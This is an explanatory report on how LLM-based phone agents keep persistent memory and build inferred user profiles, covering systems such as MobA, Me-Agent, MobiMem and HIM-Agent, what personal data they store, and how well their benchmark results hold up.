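# Persistent memory and inferred user profiles in phone agents: what is stored and what it exposes

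## What phone agents are and why they keep a memory

A phone agent is a program built on a large language model that operates a phone's apps through the screen on its user's behalf. The user types or says what they want, such as a taxi or a grocery order, and the program opens the right app and taps, types and scrolls until the job is done or needs only a confirmation. Many phone agents also keep a persistent memory, which holds information the agent can use in later tasks. Some of this information is about apps, such as the location of the reorder button in a delivery app. Some is about the user, such as a home address, a preferred taxi company or the hour they usually leave work, and these entries make up the user profile. Users state part of the profile themselves, and the agent infers the rest from what they do.

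Phone automation is older than language models. The survey *LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces it back through software-testing tools and apps such as Tasker and Apple's Shortcuts, which follow if-then rules that someone has to write in advance. Such a script can fail when an app moves a button. A language model can read an unfamiliar screen and find the button, so one agent can handle many apps without a separate script for each.

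### How an agent takes one step

No agent can plan every tap beforehand, because it does not know which screens will appear. Liu and colleagues use the example of ordering a latte in the Starbucks app, where the next screen may depend on the network, on the day's promotions and on the page the user last had open. The agent therefore works in a loop:

1. It receives the user's request along with a screenshot, a text description of the screen, or both.
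2. The model chooses one action, such as tapping an icon, typing a word or swiping down.
3. The phone executes the action, and the screen changes.
4. The agent captures the new screen and chooses again, until it reaches the goal or has to hand over to the user.

The text description usually comes from Android itself, which can list every element on a screen with its label and whether a user can tap or edit it. *Explore, Select, Derive, and Recall* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes a research system, later renamed MobileGPT, that removes details such as text colour from this list, rewrites it as simple HTML and numbers each element. This shortened the description by 85.2% on average. The model can then reply with a brief instruction, such as to click element 3. Screenshots are bulkier, but they show icons and layout that the list often misses. Either form may give the model more than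 the task needs. For example, the opening page of a ride app may show the user's recent destinations as well as the search box.

Researchers model the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. The phone's state *s* includes the open app, the network, the battery and the progress of the task. The agent takes an action *a*, and the phone moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). Most taps have a predictable result, but a slow connection or a pop-up can change it. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only some of the state. The missing information may be technical or personal. For example, the user's address is often not on the current screen, so the agent has to get it from somewhere else.

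The model that makes the choices often runs on a company's servers, so any input it uses must leave the phone. Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way. With Google's commercial agent, the app runs on the phone while cloud processing determines where to scroll, tap and type, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits*.

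### Memory within a task and between tasks

An agent needs some memory to finish even one task. If a user asks it to find a hotel's address in an email and put it into a map, the agent must remember the address while it changes apps. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for memory in phone agents, calls this short-term or in-session memory. In Mobile-Agent-v2, one of the systems in the survey by Liu and colleagues, a memory unit stores task-related content from earlier screens for the model to consult. The agent can discard all of this information when the task ends.

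Long-term memory carries over between tasks. *MemGUI-Bench* defines it as experience that the agent accumulates from each interaction, successful or failed, and turns into reusable skills and knowledge. This definition best fits knowledge of how apps work. AutoDroid, for example, records which action leads from one screen to the next, and AppAgent compiles documents from its own exploration and from human demonstrations. A note that past orders are under the account menu is true for every customer of the app and reveals little about any of them, unlike a note that the user lives at 14 Elm Street.

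The boundary blurs in practice. The saved steps for sending a message can include the recipient's name. Even collecting app knowledge can involve watching the user. MobileGPT learned which screens an app contains partly by pressing buttons at random and partly by tracking the user's own app use in the background.

A language model can use only its training and what is in its input, so a stored entry has no effect until the agent adds it to that input. The input has limited room, so the agent selects the entries that seem relevant to the new request and adds only those, a step called retrieval. One common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, produced so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agent computes the list for "get me a ride home", compares it with the lists for its stored entries and selects the few entries whose lists are closest.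 "The user lives at 14 Elm Street" can be among them although it shares no word with the request. If the model runs in the cloud, the agent then sends that address to the company's servers with the screenshot, even when the memory is stored on the phone.

### What memory fills in

The request "Get me a ride home" leaves out several details that someone who knows the speaker would already know but an agent would not.

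| Missing detail | Agent without memory | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Where home is | Asks, or looks for a saved address in an app | Fills in the stored address |
| Which ride app to use | Asks, or picks one of those on the phone | Picks the one the user has usually chosen |
| Which class of car | Asks, or accepts the app's default | Picks the user's usual class |
| How many passengers tonight | Asks, or guesses | Still has to ask |

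*PerPilot* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents an add-on for phone agents that handles a similar request, "Navigate to my home". A model first marks "my home" as a phrase whose meaning depends on the user. It then looks in a store of personal details, which starts out empty. If the address is missing, the model works out which app on the phone probably holds it and sends the agent to fetch it, for example from the shopping app Taobao. The add-on saves the address for next time. The agent asks the user only if the search fails. An address given to a shop for deliveries can therefore end up in the agent's memory without the user ever giving it to the agent.

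Wang and colleagues tested the add-on with 75 requests across 27 apps. The success rate rose from 12.0% to 68.0% for UI-TARS, an existing agent, from 9.3% to 49.3% for Mobile-Agent-v2, and from 10.7% to 46.7% for AppAgent. These gains come from the lookup, the search through apps and the questions to the user combined, so they do not show how much memory alone contributes. The low scores without the add-on show that these agents usually fail at ordinary personal requests when they cannot find out what "home" or "mom" refers to. Asking the user every time would also work, but Wang and colleagues reject it as the normal method because frequent questions make the agent inconvenient.

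The last row of the table is harder because an agent can't work it out from past rides. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Apple and Ohio State University tested whether agents can tell which missing details they can find in a user's history and which they can't. They wrote 130 incomplete requests for a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps and one invented owner with 3,051 past events. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the history, but only the user knows the time and the size of the party. Some requests deliberately went against habit. For example, a person who normally takes the cheap class of car may want a premium one for a special trip, and the agent must follow the request.

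Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models. It met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out the basic operations, such as making a reservation, but got everything right for the user in only 47.7% of tasks. It was right on 76.3% of the details that the history could settle and 51.3% of those that only the user could supply. It had asked about just 44% of the latter. When the researchers added a separate phase for clarifying questions, agents could ask for more of what they needed and succeed more often, but more of their questions were unnecessary. The experiment used only one invented person, and it didn't test how well agents build a memory, because all seven received the history ready-made as text. But agents commonly failed by guessing even with a full and accurate history, and when an agent fills gaps without saying so, the user has little chance to notice which details came from the profile.

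### From stored steps to user profiles

Early work on persistent memory in phone agents was mostly about speed and cost. In 2023 Lee and colleagues observed that a task which took a person about 30 seconds could take a language model more than two minutes and cost over a dollar each time. Their system, MobileGPT, works out a task once and saves the procedure. It lists what each screen allows, selects the sub-task that leads towards the goal, works out the individual taps and stores the result in three layers: tasks, sub-tasks and actions. After learning to message Bob, it can reuse the steps to message Alice, and it can reuse the contact search in other tasks.

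The first version of MobileGPT, tested on 50 tasks in five apps, repeated learned tasks with 100% accuracy. It took 69% less time and cost 77% less than a GPT-4 agent without memory. Lee, Wasi and colleagues extended the evaluation to 185 tasks in 18 apps (*MobileGPT*, 2023). MobileGPT's memory mainly holds procedures. The stored step for finding a contact has a blank for the name and a question to ask the user: "who are you looking for?"

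Later systems try to fill this gap. Phone makers were already advertising something similar in October 2024. That month Honor released its YOYO Agent, which Liu and colleagues describe as learning from user behaviour and ordering drinks to suit the user's preferences. The Chinese phone maker vivo and the AI company Zhipu also released phone agents in the same month. PerPilot followed in August 2025 and stores facts such as which contact is "mom". Such facts tend to stay the same for years, and a user could check them at a glance.

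*Me-Agent* (2026) requires more inference. Some requests in its test set leave out the app, so the agent has to choose between, say, NetEase Music and QQ Music. Others also leave out the preferred content. The agent must infer the missing details from the user's past behaviour. It learns from 15 of each user's requests and is tested on another five. An inferred preference is a choice the agent attributes to someone because it recurs in past tasks. It can be wrong in ways that a stored address cannot. For example, a person may have opened QQ Music all week because a friend kept sending links to it.

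### What is on sale now

Google's screen automation for its assistant Gemini is a prominent phone agent on the market. Google announced it on 25 February 2026 in *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android*, which gives booking a ride home as one of its first examples. The user holds down the power button and makes a request, then can do other things while Gemini works in the background. Gemini normally stops before the last step. Google's shop page, *Task Assistance with Gemini*, says the user always confirms the final order or booking. But the help page, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, warns that mistakes could include a purchase without permission and says the user is responsible for what Gemini does.

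Google's *Android Computer Control* describes the part of Android that lets Gemini operate apps. An assistant preinstalled by the phone's maker requests a session covering up to six apps, and Android asks the user for permission. The apps then run on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software, where the assistant captures images and sends taps, swipes and text. The user can watch and take over, and Gemini may pause and hand over control for passwords and payment details.

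The feature is still an adults-only beta, but it has spread quickly. It started in the United States and South Korea, and Google extended it to the UK, India and Japan in November 2026. *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop* (Keverenge, 2026) lists those five countries as current, with a link to Google's help page, and notes that the Pixel 10 does not qualify in South Korea. In the three new countries, the feature runs on the Pixel 10, the Pixel 11 and Samsung's Galaxy S26, according to *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026).

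Google names four groups of tasks:

- booking rides, flights and accommodation
- buying tickets to events and experiences
- buying and selling products
- ordering food and groceries

Google does not publish a full list of the apps Gemini can operate, but Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found one that Google's servers send to phones. The feature began in March with six apps. By 12 November the list for the stable version of Android had 114, and a test version had 20 more. Gemini can operate only apps on the list, and at least two of those, Microsoft Word and Outlook, did not work yet. Even so, one agent can now handle a person's travel, meals and shopping, which were previously spread across dozens of companies' apps.

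Some of Google's sample requests, such as "Reorder my last coffee" and "Order groceries to my mom's house," depend on knowledge about the user. In *The Intelligent OS*, a post for app developers, McCullough (2026) explains that Gemini can complete such tasks with the context already available in the apps. A coffee app has its own record of past orders, so the agent can find the last one there without having kept a copy. Google is also building features that carry personal details from one app to another. *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* describes an opt-in tool that fills in forms on the phone with relevant information from the user's connected apps.

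## What the agent stores and in what form

Research systems give the clearest view of a phone agent's memory because their developers publish the design and sometimes the stored entries. Four of these systems, MobA, ClawGUI-Agent, Me-Agent and MobiMem, build a user profile in broadly the same way. A language model reads a record of what happened on the phone and writes entries about what seems worth keeping. The agent then retrieves some of these entries for later requests. Each entry is the model's interpretation of what the user did, so it can be wrong even when the record is accurate.

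### MobA: a sentence about the user

A memory entry can be a single sentence. *MOBA* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who has asked the agent to schedule a meeting in Google Calendar and, another time, to cancel the day's events there. MobA infers from these two tasks that the user prefers Google Calendar and saves that preference as a sentence. The user later asks when they will reach their destination the next day. Because the phone has two calendar apps, the agent checks the saved sentence and opens Google Calendar to find the trip.

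MobA keeps this sentence in its user memory, along with habitual commands and requirements that the user tends to leave unsaid. It has four other memories:

- Task memory holds the history of earlier tasks, including how the agent divided them up, what it did, whether it succeeded and what it concluded.
- App memory describes what each app does and what the agent has seen there.
- Page memory records earlier steps on a particular screen, such as where to find a button.
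- Action memory tracks the operations in the current task.

One part of the agent draws on these memories to split a request into sub-tasks, and another part uses them to choose the taps.

Zhu and colleagues tested MobA on 50 tasks in ten apps that are popular in China. It completed 28 with its memory and 22 without, while Mobile-Agent-v2 completed 17 and AppAgent six. MobA's gain from memory is weak evidence that a user profile helps, because the researchers switched off all five memories at once, along with the worked examples in the model's input. They found that memory helped most in tasks that span two apps, where the agent has to carry a detail such as a travel date from one screen to another. Without its memories, MobA could draw only on the current step and those just before it. At least part of the gain therefore comes from remembering earlier screens, which does not require a user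 profile.

### ClawGUI-Agent: facts with embeddings

*ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes ClawGUI-Agent, an agent from Zhejiang University that operates Android phones, iPhones and HarmonyOS phones. The agent extracts facts from its interactions while it carries out a task. It looks for contacts' names and their relationships to the user, frequently used apps, habits and preferences. It saves each fact with an embedding and, for each new request, retrieves the *k* facts that match most closely, where *k* is a set number.

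If a user asks the agent to send photos to their sister Anna, the agent could save that Anna is the user's sister and use this weeks later when asked to "tell my sister I'm running late". The entry is also a fact about Anna, who may not know that the agent exists.

A system that stores a fact as an embedding, a list of numbers that people can't read, must also keep the fact in a form that it can turn back into text, because the model works with words. The stored fact can therefore still be read. ClawGUI-Agent merges duplicate entries to keep its memory small, but this removes little of what the memory reveals. If ten tasks each show that Anna is the user's sister, one merged entry reveals as much as ten separate ones.

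Tang and colleagues do not give the value of *k* or explain how similar two facts must be before the agent merges them. Their experiments cover training a model and reproducing published test results, so they do not show how often the extracted facts are right. The front page of the code repository, ZJU-REAL's *ClawGUI*, has one line on how the memory works, which states that the agent learns preferences automatically and adds them to later tasks. It also mentions a web interface for inspecting the memory. The page does give a default for a separate feature that saves procedures as reusable skills. That feature is off by default, and the stated reason is that it lengthens the model's input.

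The same page describes a version with long-term memory that runs on a single Android phone, without a desktop computer. Its models still run in the cloud, so retrieved facts leave the phone. In April 2026 the project page, ZJU-REAL's *Build, Evaluate, and Deploy GUI Agents* (2026), listed an on-device agent "for privacy" among its future plans.

Some newer designs collect data more steadily. *KnowAct-GUIClaw* describes another assistant that operates apps through the screen and continuously stores user profiles and feedback.

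### Me-Agent: general preferences and app-specific memory

Me-Agent has the most fully documented writing process of the four, because the paper prints the instructions to the model. The system learns from requests the user has made, such as "Open QQ Music to play the song 'My Future'". According to *Me-Agent*, it processes each request as follows:

1. The agent carries out the request twice, with some randomness so that the attempts can differ.
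2. A model that can read images examines the screenshots from each attempt. It gives a score between 0 and 1, based on whether the agent reached the goal, took valid steps, produced a visible result and made errors.
3. A language model summarises both attempts, compares them and writes five to eight short lessons, which the paper calls experiences.
4. The model compares each new experience with those already in memory. It adds the experience, uses it to update an old one or discards it.
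5. A final pass resolves conflicts and merges experiences that overlap. The instructions limit each one to 50 words.

Most types of experience are about how apps work, such as where a search icon is or what shows that a task is finished. But user preferences come first in the instructions. The model is told to look for preferred apps, frequent destinations, shopping and music habits, and routines, and to include percentages where it can infer them.

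The instructions also protect preferences from removal. The model may discard other experiences that add nothing new, but it must always add a preference or use it to update an existing one. In the final pass, it should never delete a preference "unless absolutely necessary". These rules make sense for a system meant to learn what the user likes, but they also mean that the profile will tend to grow and an old interest is likely to stay in it.

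The general pool of experiences goes directly into the model's input. Me-Agent keeps its app-specific memory out of that input until a task needs it. This memory lists the user's apps by category, such as music or shopping. For each app, it stores workflows, which are steps that have worked before, and content preferences, such as favourite songs. Only attempts that score high enough can contribute to it.

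When the user says "Play my favorite song", the agent first has to choose an app. *Me-Agent* writes this choice as

*a\** = argmax P(*a* | *E*), over all apps *a* in the music category,

where *E* is the pool of experiences and P(*a* | *E*) is the probability that the user prefers app *a*. "Argmax" means the app for which this probability is highest. The agent then retrieves the closest matches from the content stored under that app, and a language model picks one of them.

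The general pool raises a concern about data minimisation, the principle of using only the personal data a task requires. The paper describes the whole pool as part of the model's input in one passage, but only "relevant experiences" in another. If the whole pool is included, a request for a song also sends the model data on what the user reads, buys and searches for.

### What ordinary entries reveal

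*Me-Agent* prints 15 of the 49 experiences that the agent learned in one case. Five of them describe the user's preferences, and in paraphrase they are:

- The user looks for films and television series in a section of Douban, a Chinese review app.
- The user searches for specific products, such as a MacBook Air, in the shopping app JD.
- The user prefers QQ Music for music.
- The user prefers WeChat Reading for novels.
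- The user often searches the social app Xiaohongshu for weight-loss tips and has a strong interest in them.

The first four entries might not embarrass many people. The fifth suggests a concern about body weight, which some users would not want an employer, an insurer or a relative to know about. Yet the agent stores it in the same form as the preference for a music app. Each printed entry consists of an identifier, a category label and a sentence or two, with no marking for sensitive subjects, no date and no link to the task that produced it.

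The weight-loss search also appears in entries that are supposed to be about the app. One lists the steps for the search: open Xiaohongshu, tap the search icon and select "weight loss tips" from the search history. Another marks the task complete when the results for those words appear. Deleting the preference but keeping the "app knowledge" would leave the search term in two memory entries.

The word "often" may also be wrong. The same appendix lists the 15 training requests of an example user, whose apps match those in the printed entries, though the entries may describe a different person. This user asked once each for fat-loss tips, information on body-fat rates and fitness strategies, but the agent ran every training request several times. Its own repeated searches may therefore have filled the search history from which it concluded that the user had a strong interest.

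### How well Me-Agent's memory works

The test set, User FingerTip, covers 60 users and 33 apps in 12 categories. It has 300 requests that leave out the app and 267 that leave out both the app and the specific content. *Me-Agent* compares the system with two agents that do not model preferences:

| Agent | Right app, app omitted | Task completed, app omitted | Right app, app and content omitted | Task completed, app and content omitted |
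|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 40% | 60% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Me-Agent | 100% | 80% | 100% | 50% |

The perfect scores for choosing an app are less impressive than they look. The test counts a choice as correct if it is the user's most-used app in that category, and the training requests name the app. The example user played every song in QQ Music, did all their shopping in JD and read both books in WeChat Reading, so there was little to infer. Real users may keep two music apps for different purposes, so the most-used one will sometimes be the wrong choice.

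Working out what the user wanted was harder than choosing the right app. Even with the right app, Me-Agent completed only half of the tasks that required both. It scored 0.534 when a language model rated how well its reasoning matched the user's preferences, about twice the score of the other agents.

The completion figures are rough. A task should count as complete only if the agent meets every requirement, so the share of complete tasks can't be higher than the average share of sub-goals achieved. But the researchers reported that Me-Agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 100% of the requests without an app name and achieved only 92% of the sub-goals. The results are evidence that a record of past choices helps an agent choose the usual app, but weaker evidence of how well it understands a person's tastes.

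### MobiMem: a graph of concepts and entities

MobiMem takes in more of the phone's activity than the other three. *Beyond Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as part of an operating system that gives agents system metadata, such as screenshots and voice recordings, from which to learn the user's habits. MobiMem also learns from traces, the records of steps in earlier tasks. Its other memories update when a task ends, but profile updates arrive continuously and run in the background at the lowest priority. Such a profile could therefore grow while the user is not using the agent.

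MobiMem stores the profile as a graph, a network of items (nodes) and the links between them. Some nodes are general concepts, such as travel or food. Others are entities, such as a particular hotel, and hold details as key-value pairs, such as "room: quiet". Entities link only to concepts, while concepts can also link to one another. The links have no labels, so they show only that two nodes are related. A shorter path between nodes generally means a closer relationship.

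Suppose the user reviews a hotel. MobiMem updates the graph in four steps:

1. It uses embeddings to find the nodes most closely related to the review.
2. It sends those nodes, their links and the new information to a language model in a single call.
3. The model returns a set of changes, which may alter the details of an existing entity or add a new one.
4. The system applies all the changes together.

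If too many entities collect under one concept, the model splits it. Travel might become business travel and leisure travel, with each hotel moved to the concept that fits. This is meant to make retrieval more precise, but the graph now also records which trips the model has classified as work.

Retrieval does not need a language model. Suppose the user asks for help with a weekend trip and some food:

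1. MobiMem compares the embedding of the request with those of all concepts and entities and selects the *k* closest as starting points. Here they might be travel and food.
2. From each starting point it collects the directly linked nodes, then the nodes linked to those, and so on. This is a breadth-first search.
3. It divides the space available for profile information into *k* equal shares and fills them in turn, so that one subject can't crowd out the others.

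In the test, the space was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With two starting points, each would get 1,000 tokens. The procedure fills the space with whatever is near the starting points, so the amount of personal information that reaches the model depends partly on the size of the space. A short request could retrieve far more of the profile than it needs.

### How MobiMem performed

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the profile memory with 20 invented users. Each had 500 past requests and 30 new ones across shopping, hotels, travel, food delivery and entertainment. The past requests stated the user's preferences. One user, for example, wanted a direct train from Chengdu to Luzhou at about 11 am to visit relatives, would accept second class to save money and usually booked three days ahead. The new requests left such details out, so the system had to find them in the profile and rewrite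 the request to include them.

The main measure, profile alignment, is the percentage of required details that appear in the rewritten request. The researchers compared MobiMem with a plain list of texts searched by embedding and a more elaborate graph, GraphRAG, that needs a language model for retrieval as well as for updates.

| Memory | Profile alignment | Time to retrieve | Time to update |
|---|---|---|---|
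| List of texts | 66.4% | 19.58 ms | 1.76 ms |
| GraphRAG | 81.1% | 6,675.82 ms | 37,688.73 ms |
| MobiMem | 83.1% | 23.83 ms | 6,138.87 ms |

MobiMem is much more accurate than the list and almost as fast to search. It is only two percentage points more accurate than GraphRAG, but it retrieves information 280 times faster. It still missed about one required detail in six.

The test leaves out the parts of the design that raise the most serious privacy questions. MobiMem learned from written requests, so the 83.1% does not show how accurately it could infer preferences from screenshots or voice recordings. The score also does not fall when the system retrieves details the task does not need. Language models polished the past requests, identified which details each new request required and checked whether those details were present, so the score also depends on their judgements.

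Speed also depends on how much the agent has stored. With 1,000 nodes, the graph took up 13.49 MB and the initial search took 21 ms, rising to 1.29 seconds with 100,000 nodes. A phone can therefore hold and search a detailed profile without much trouble, and limited storage alone will not force an agent to delete what it has stored.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that a flagship smartphone already uses two parts of MobiMem, Experience Memory and AgentRR, but they do not list its profile memory as deployed. Experience Memory stores task templates with blanks for details such as a product or a contact, and AgentRR records the agent's actions so that it can replay them. Their report is therefore evidence that parts of an agent's memory have reached a commercial phone, but not that this phone builds the kind of user profile in the test.

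### Personal details outside the user profile

AgentRR is designed to record the screen at each decision, including a screenshot and a list of its elements, along with the action the agent chose. If the task is to reply to a message, the screenshot may show the conversation. The long-term store appears to keep much less. In tests by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, about 6,000 saved actions took up 1.54 MB, far too little space for 6,000 full screenshots.

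The saved actions can still contain personal details. MobiMem can reuse a step such as typing a contact's name only if the name matches one from an earlier task, so it has to keep the earlier name for comparison. The record of how the agent filled in a template therefore identifies the contact, even though the template itself has only a blank for the name.

In MobA's travel example, the agent reads the calendar and concludes that the user will take train G104 to Nanjing. Zhu and colleagues include such conclusions in task memory, so a travel plan can also end up there, outside the user memory. ClawGUI-Agent saves every task as an episode for replay and for building datasets, according to ZJU-REAL. An episode could preserve details that the agent never extracted as facts.

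An inventory of what these agents store therefore has to include their records of tasks as well as their user profiles:

| Type of data | Source on the phone | Stored form | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts and their relationship to the user | Interactions during tasks | Fact with an embedding | ClawGUI-Agent |
| Frequently used apps | Interactions during tasks | Fact with an embedding | ClawGUI-Agent |
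| Preferred apps | Past requests and tasks | Sentence | MobA, Me-Agent |
| Habitual commands | Past requests | Entry in user memory | MobA |
| Home address, workplace and accounts | System metadata and task traces | Keys with values in a graph | MobiMem |
| Hotel, food and shopping preferences | System metadata and task traces | Keys with values in a graph | MobiMem |
| Favourite songs, books and products | Successful tasks in each app | Content preference filed under the app | Me-Agent |
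| Search terms and interests | Requests and the app's search history | Sentence, saved steps and sign of completion | Me-Agent |
| Travel plans | Calendar screen | Conclusion in task memory | MobA |
| Names and other details entered in a task | The agent's earlier actions | Value saved with an action | MobiMem |
| Screen contents | Each step of a task | Screenshot and list of elements, at least during recording | MobiMem |
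| Complete tasks | Every task the agent carries out | Episode for replay | ClawGUI-Agent |

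## How repeated actions become habits, percentages and routines

An agent can also add to the user profile by comparing the task records in this inventory. One taxi to an office building on a Tuesday morning might be an errand. After ten such mornings, an agent could infer that the user prefers a particular taxi app, or that they travel to that building every weekday at about eight. The weekday trip is a routine, an action the user repeats at similar times or in similar situations. An agent that has learned a routine may suggest the next ride before the user asks.

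Me-Agent and MobiMem leave most of this judgement to a language model. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quantifies it. The paper introduces AndroidIntent, a test set of preferences and routines found in real phone records, and HIM-Agent, a memory system designed to learn both.

### Measuring repetition

A record in AndroidIntent describes one task and has five fields:

- the instruction, such as "order a taxi to the office"
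- the time
- the scenario, which is a type of place such as a home, a school or an office
- the actions, meaning the user's taps, swipes and typing
- the screens the user saw along the way

Lyu and colleagues put each person's records in date order, treated the first 80% as history and compared each later record with it. They began with the wording. They turned every instruction into an embedding and found the *k* past instructions closest to the new one, with *k* set to 10. The similarity score is the average over those ten:

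*S* = (1/*k*) Σ cos(*v*, *vᵢ*)

Here *v* is the embedding of the new instruction and *vᵢ* is the embedding of a past one. The cosine is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. The score is an average, so it depends on both how often the user has made similar requests and how similar they are. A request with one perfect match and nine matches at 0.3 scores 0.37, while a request with ten matches at 0.8 scores 0.8.

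A user may make a frequent request at any hour, in which case an agent can't tell when to suggest it. The researchers therefore measured how widely the ten past records were scattered in time and place. They used entropy, which is zero when every record falls in the same category and grows as the records spread over more of them. For time, the formula is

*Hₜ* = −Σ *p*(*d*) log₂ *p*(*d*) / log₂ 24

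where *d* is the difference in hours between a past record's time of day and the new one's, and *p*(*d*) is the share of the ten records with that difference. Dividing by log₂ 24, for the hours in a day, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. If all ten past rides started in the same hour, the entropy is 0. If they were split evenly between two hours, it is 0.22, and if they started in ten different hours, it is 0.72. The entropy for place, *Hₛ*, works in the same way with types of place instead of hours.

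### A formula that rewards irregular habits

Low entropy means a steady habit, and Lyu and colleagues explain that low values suit a request to unprompted suggestions. Yet they combine the three numbers by adding them:

*Q* = *S* + *Hₜ* + *Hₛ*

As printed, the formula gives a higher score to a request that the user makes at scattered times. An appendix gives each entropy a weight of only 0.1, which reduces the effect but doesn't reverse it. For example, two requests might both have a similarity of 0.8. The user always makes the first at the same hour and in the same type of place, so its entropies are zero and it scores 0.80. The user makes the second at ten different hours, half the time at home and half at work. With 12 types of place, its entropies are 0.72 and 0.28, and it scores 0.90. If the formula subtracted the entropies, the second request would score 0.70 and rank below the first,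 which would match the explanation.

Lyu and colleagues published the work in the proceedings of the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026. Their revised preprint, which links to the code repository for the conference version, still has the plus signs. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the printed formula. HIM-Agent uses a similar sum to recognise routines, and this filter reduced unwanted suggestions in the experiments, which would be surprising if the program favoured irregular habits. The mistake would matter more to someone who rebuilt the system from the paper, because their version would favour irregular habits.

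### One-off acts, preferences and routines

When the researchers plotted the scores of all users together, they saw three roughly bell-shaped humps. They matched these to three kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Evidence in the history | What the agent still needs from the user |
|---|---|---|
| One-off act | Few or no similar requests | A complete instruction |
| Preference | Several similar requests | A short instruction, with the usual details left out |
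| Routine | Many nearly identical requests, at similar times and places | Nothing, because time and place are enough |

The scores only picked out candidates. Student annotators then compared each candidate with the person's history and could change its label or mark it as uncertain. For each preference, they also chose a shortened, GPT-written request that the user might plausibly make, or wrote one themselves. The procedure did not include asking the phone's owner whether the preference was real. AndroidIntent can therefore be used to test whether an agent predicts what a person did next, but not to determine why they did it.

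The annotators found 775 preferences and 215 routines among 91 users, an average of about 8.5 preferences and 2.4 routines per person. About a third of the preferences concerned entertainment. Signing in to an app was the most common routine, at 14.6%, while setting alarms, checking the weather and tracking workouts each made up about 9%. One-off acts outnumbered both preferences and routines for most people, and some users had no clear routine.

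An agent therefore needs to be able to conclude that it has found nothing. In one of the comparison systems, a language model writes a profile from the user's history. Under its instructions, the model must not invent preferences when the evidence is weak, but must also return several.

### Whose records these are

The records come from *FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 21,437 tasks in 506 apps. The researchers recruited and paid 95 people in mainland China, who used their own Android phones. Two-thirds were students, and the average age was 25.9. When participants wanted to do something on their phone, they opened a research app, wrote their intention in one sentence and chose the type of place they were in. They then carried out the task while the app recorded their actions and the screens and uploaded everything to a server.

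*FingerTip 20K* describes a one-month plan in which each person could submit up to 12 tasks a day, but Lyu and colleagues give the period as about 60 days.

This is better evidence about habits than an invented history, because people recorded things they actually wanted to do. But the app recorded only when the participant started it, and the researchers asked people not to upload private information. They also removed tasks that appeared to involve private matters, first by hand and then with the help of a model. Habits that people would rather hide are therefore likely to be missing. The recorded times may also be slightly off, because the app sometimes prompted people to record a task when they woke the screen.

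An agent that saves every task it carries out has no such gaps, so it could find more routines than the annotators did, including some that the participants would have chosen not to upload.

### How HIM-Agent learns from the records

HIM-Agent gathers similar records into groups as they arrive. It adds a record to a group if the two are consistent enough, with a threshold of 0.6. To recognise preferences, it compares the meaning of the instructions, the words they share and the actions the user took. Comparing actions helps because two requests for music can read alike even though the user opened a different app each time.

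To identify routines, the system scores each group of records by how steady the time and place are, how many records it contains and how closely they match. A group that scores above another threshold goes into a separate routine memory. Before the model suggests anything, it receives the group's most typical request and its most frequent time and place.

Lyu and colleagues tested the preference memory with Qwen3-VL, an open model that can operate a phone. They compared its choice at each step with what the user had done. One measure is the share of steps the agent got right. Another gives more weight to early steps, since opening the wrong app at the start usually makes the later steps wrong too.

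| What the agent received | Steps right | Score weighted towards early steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 26.7% | 52.9 |
| Shortened request | 20.6% | 26.6 |
| Shortened request and recent records | 21.1% | 33.2 |
| Shortened request and similar records | 22.4% | 35.4 |
| Shortened request and a profile written by GPT-5.1 | 22.3% | 35.2 |
| Shortened request and HIM-Agent's memory | 24.0% | 42.3 |

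The paper's headline gain of 15.7% is a gain of 15.7 points, from 26.6 for an agent with no history to 42.3 for HIM-Agent. The gain over the best rival memory is 6.9 points. Measured simply by the share of correct steps, HIM-Agent gains 3.4 points over the agent with no history.

The agent's weighted score was 26.3 points lower when requests left out the user's usual details than when they included them. HIM-Agent recovered about 60% of that difference, so users who state what they want still get better results than users who rely on this memory. The share of correct steps is low partly because the test counts a different route to the same result as a mistake.

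### When the agent speaks first

A second experiment, this time with GPT-5.1, tested unprompted suggestions on the 215 routines and 100 added moments when the user needed no help. The headline gain of 7.3 percentage points is in precision, the share of the agent's suggestions that came at a suitable moment. HIM-Agent reached 78.1%, compared with 70.8% for GPT-5.1 given only recent records.

Elsewhere, the paper gives that baseline's precision as 73.1%, which fits the other results. The baseline responded to about 169 of the 215 routines and raised 62 false alarms, so about 169 of its 231 responses were correct, or 73%. The gain is therefore probably about five points.

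The false alarms matter more to a user. HIM-Agent made a suggestion at 49 of the 100 moments when none was needed, down from 62. Its precision looks respectable only because two-thirds of the test moments needed a suggestion, which is unlikely on an ordinary day. If only 10 of every 100 moments needed one, HIM-Agent would respond to about eight of those and to 44 of the other 90. Only about 16% of its suggestions would then come at a suitable time.

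A well-timed suggestion can still be the wrong one. In an evaluation by a language model, 36.3% of HIM-Agent's suggestions matched what the user had wanted to do, compared with 32.0% of the baseline's. Several other agents suggested something almost every time, whether or not the moment fit a routine. UI-TARS, for example, responded to 99.1% of the routines but also gave false alarms at 97% of the other moments.

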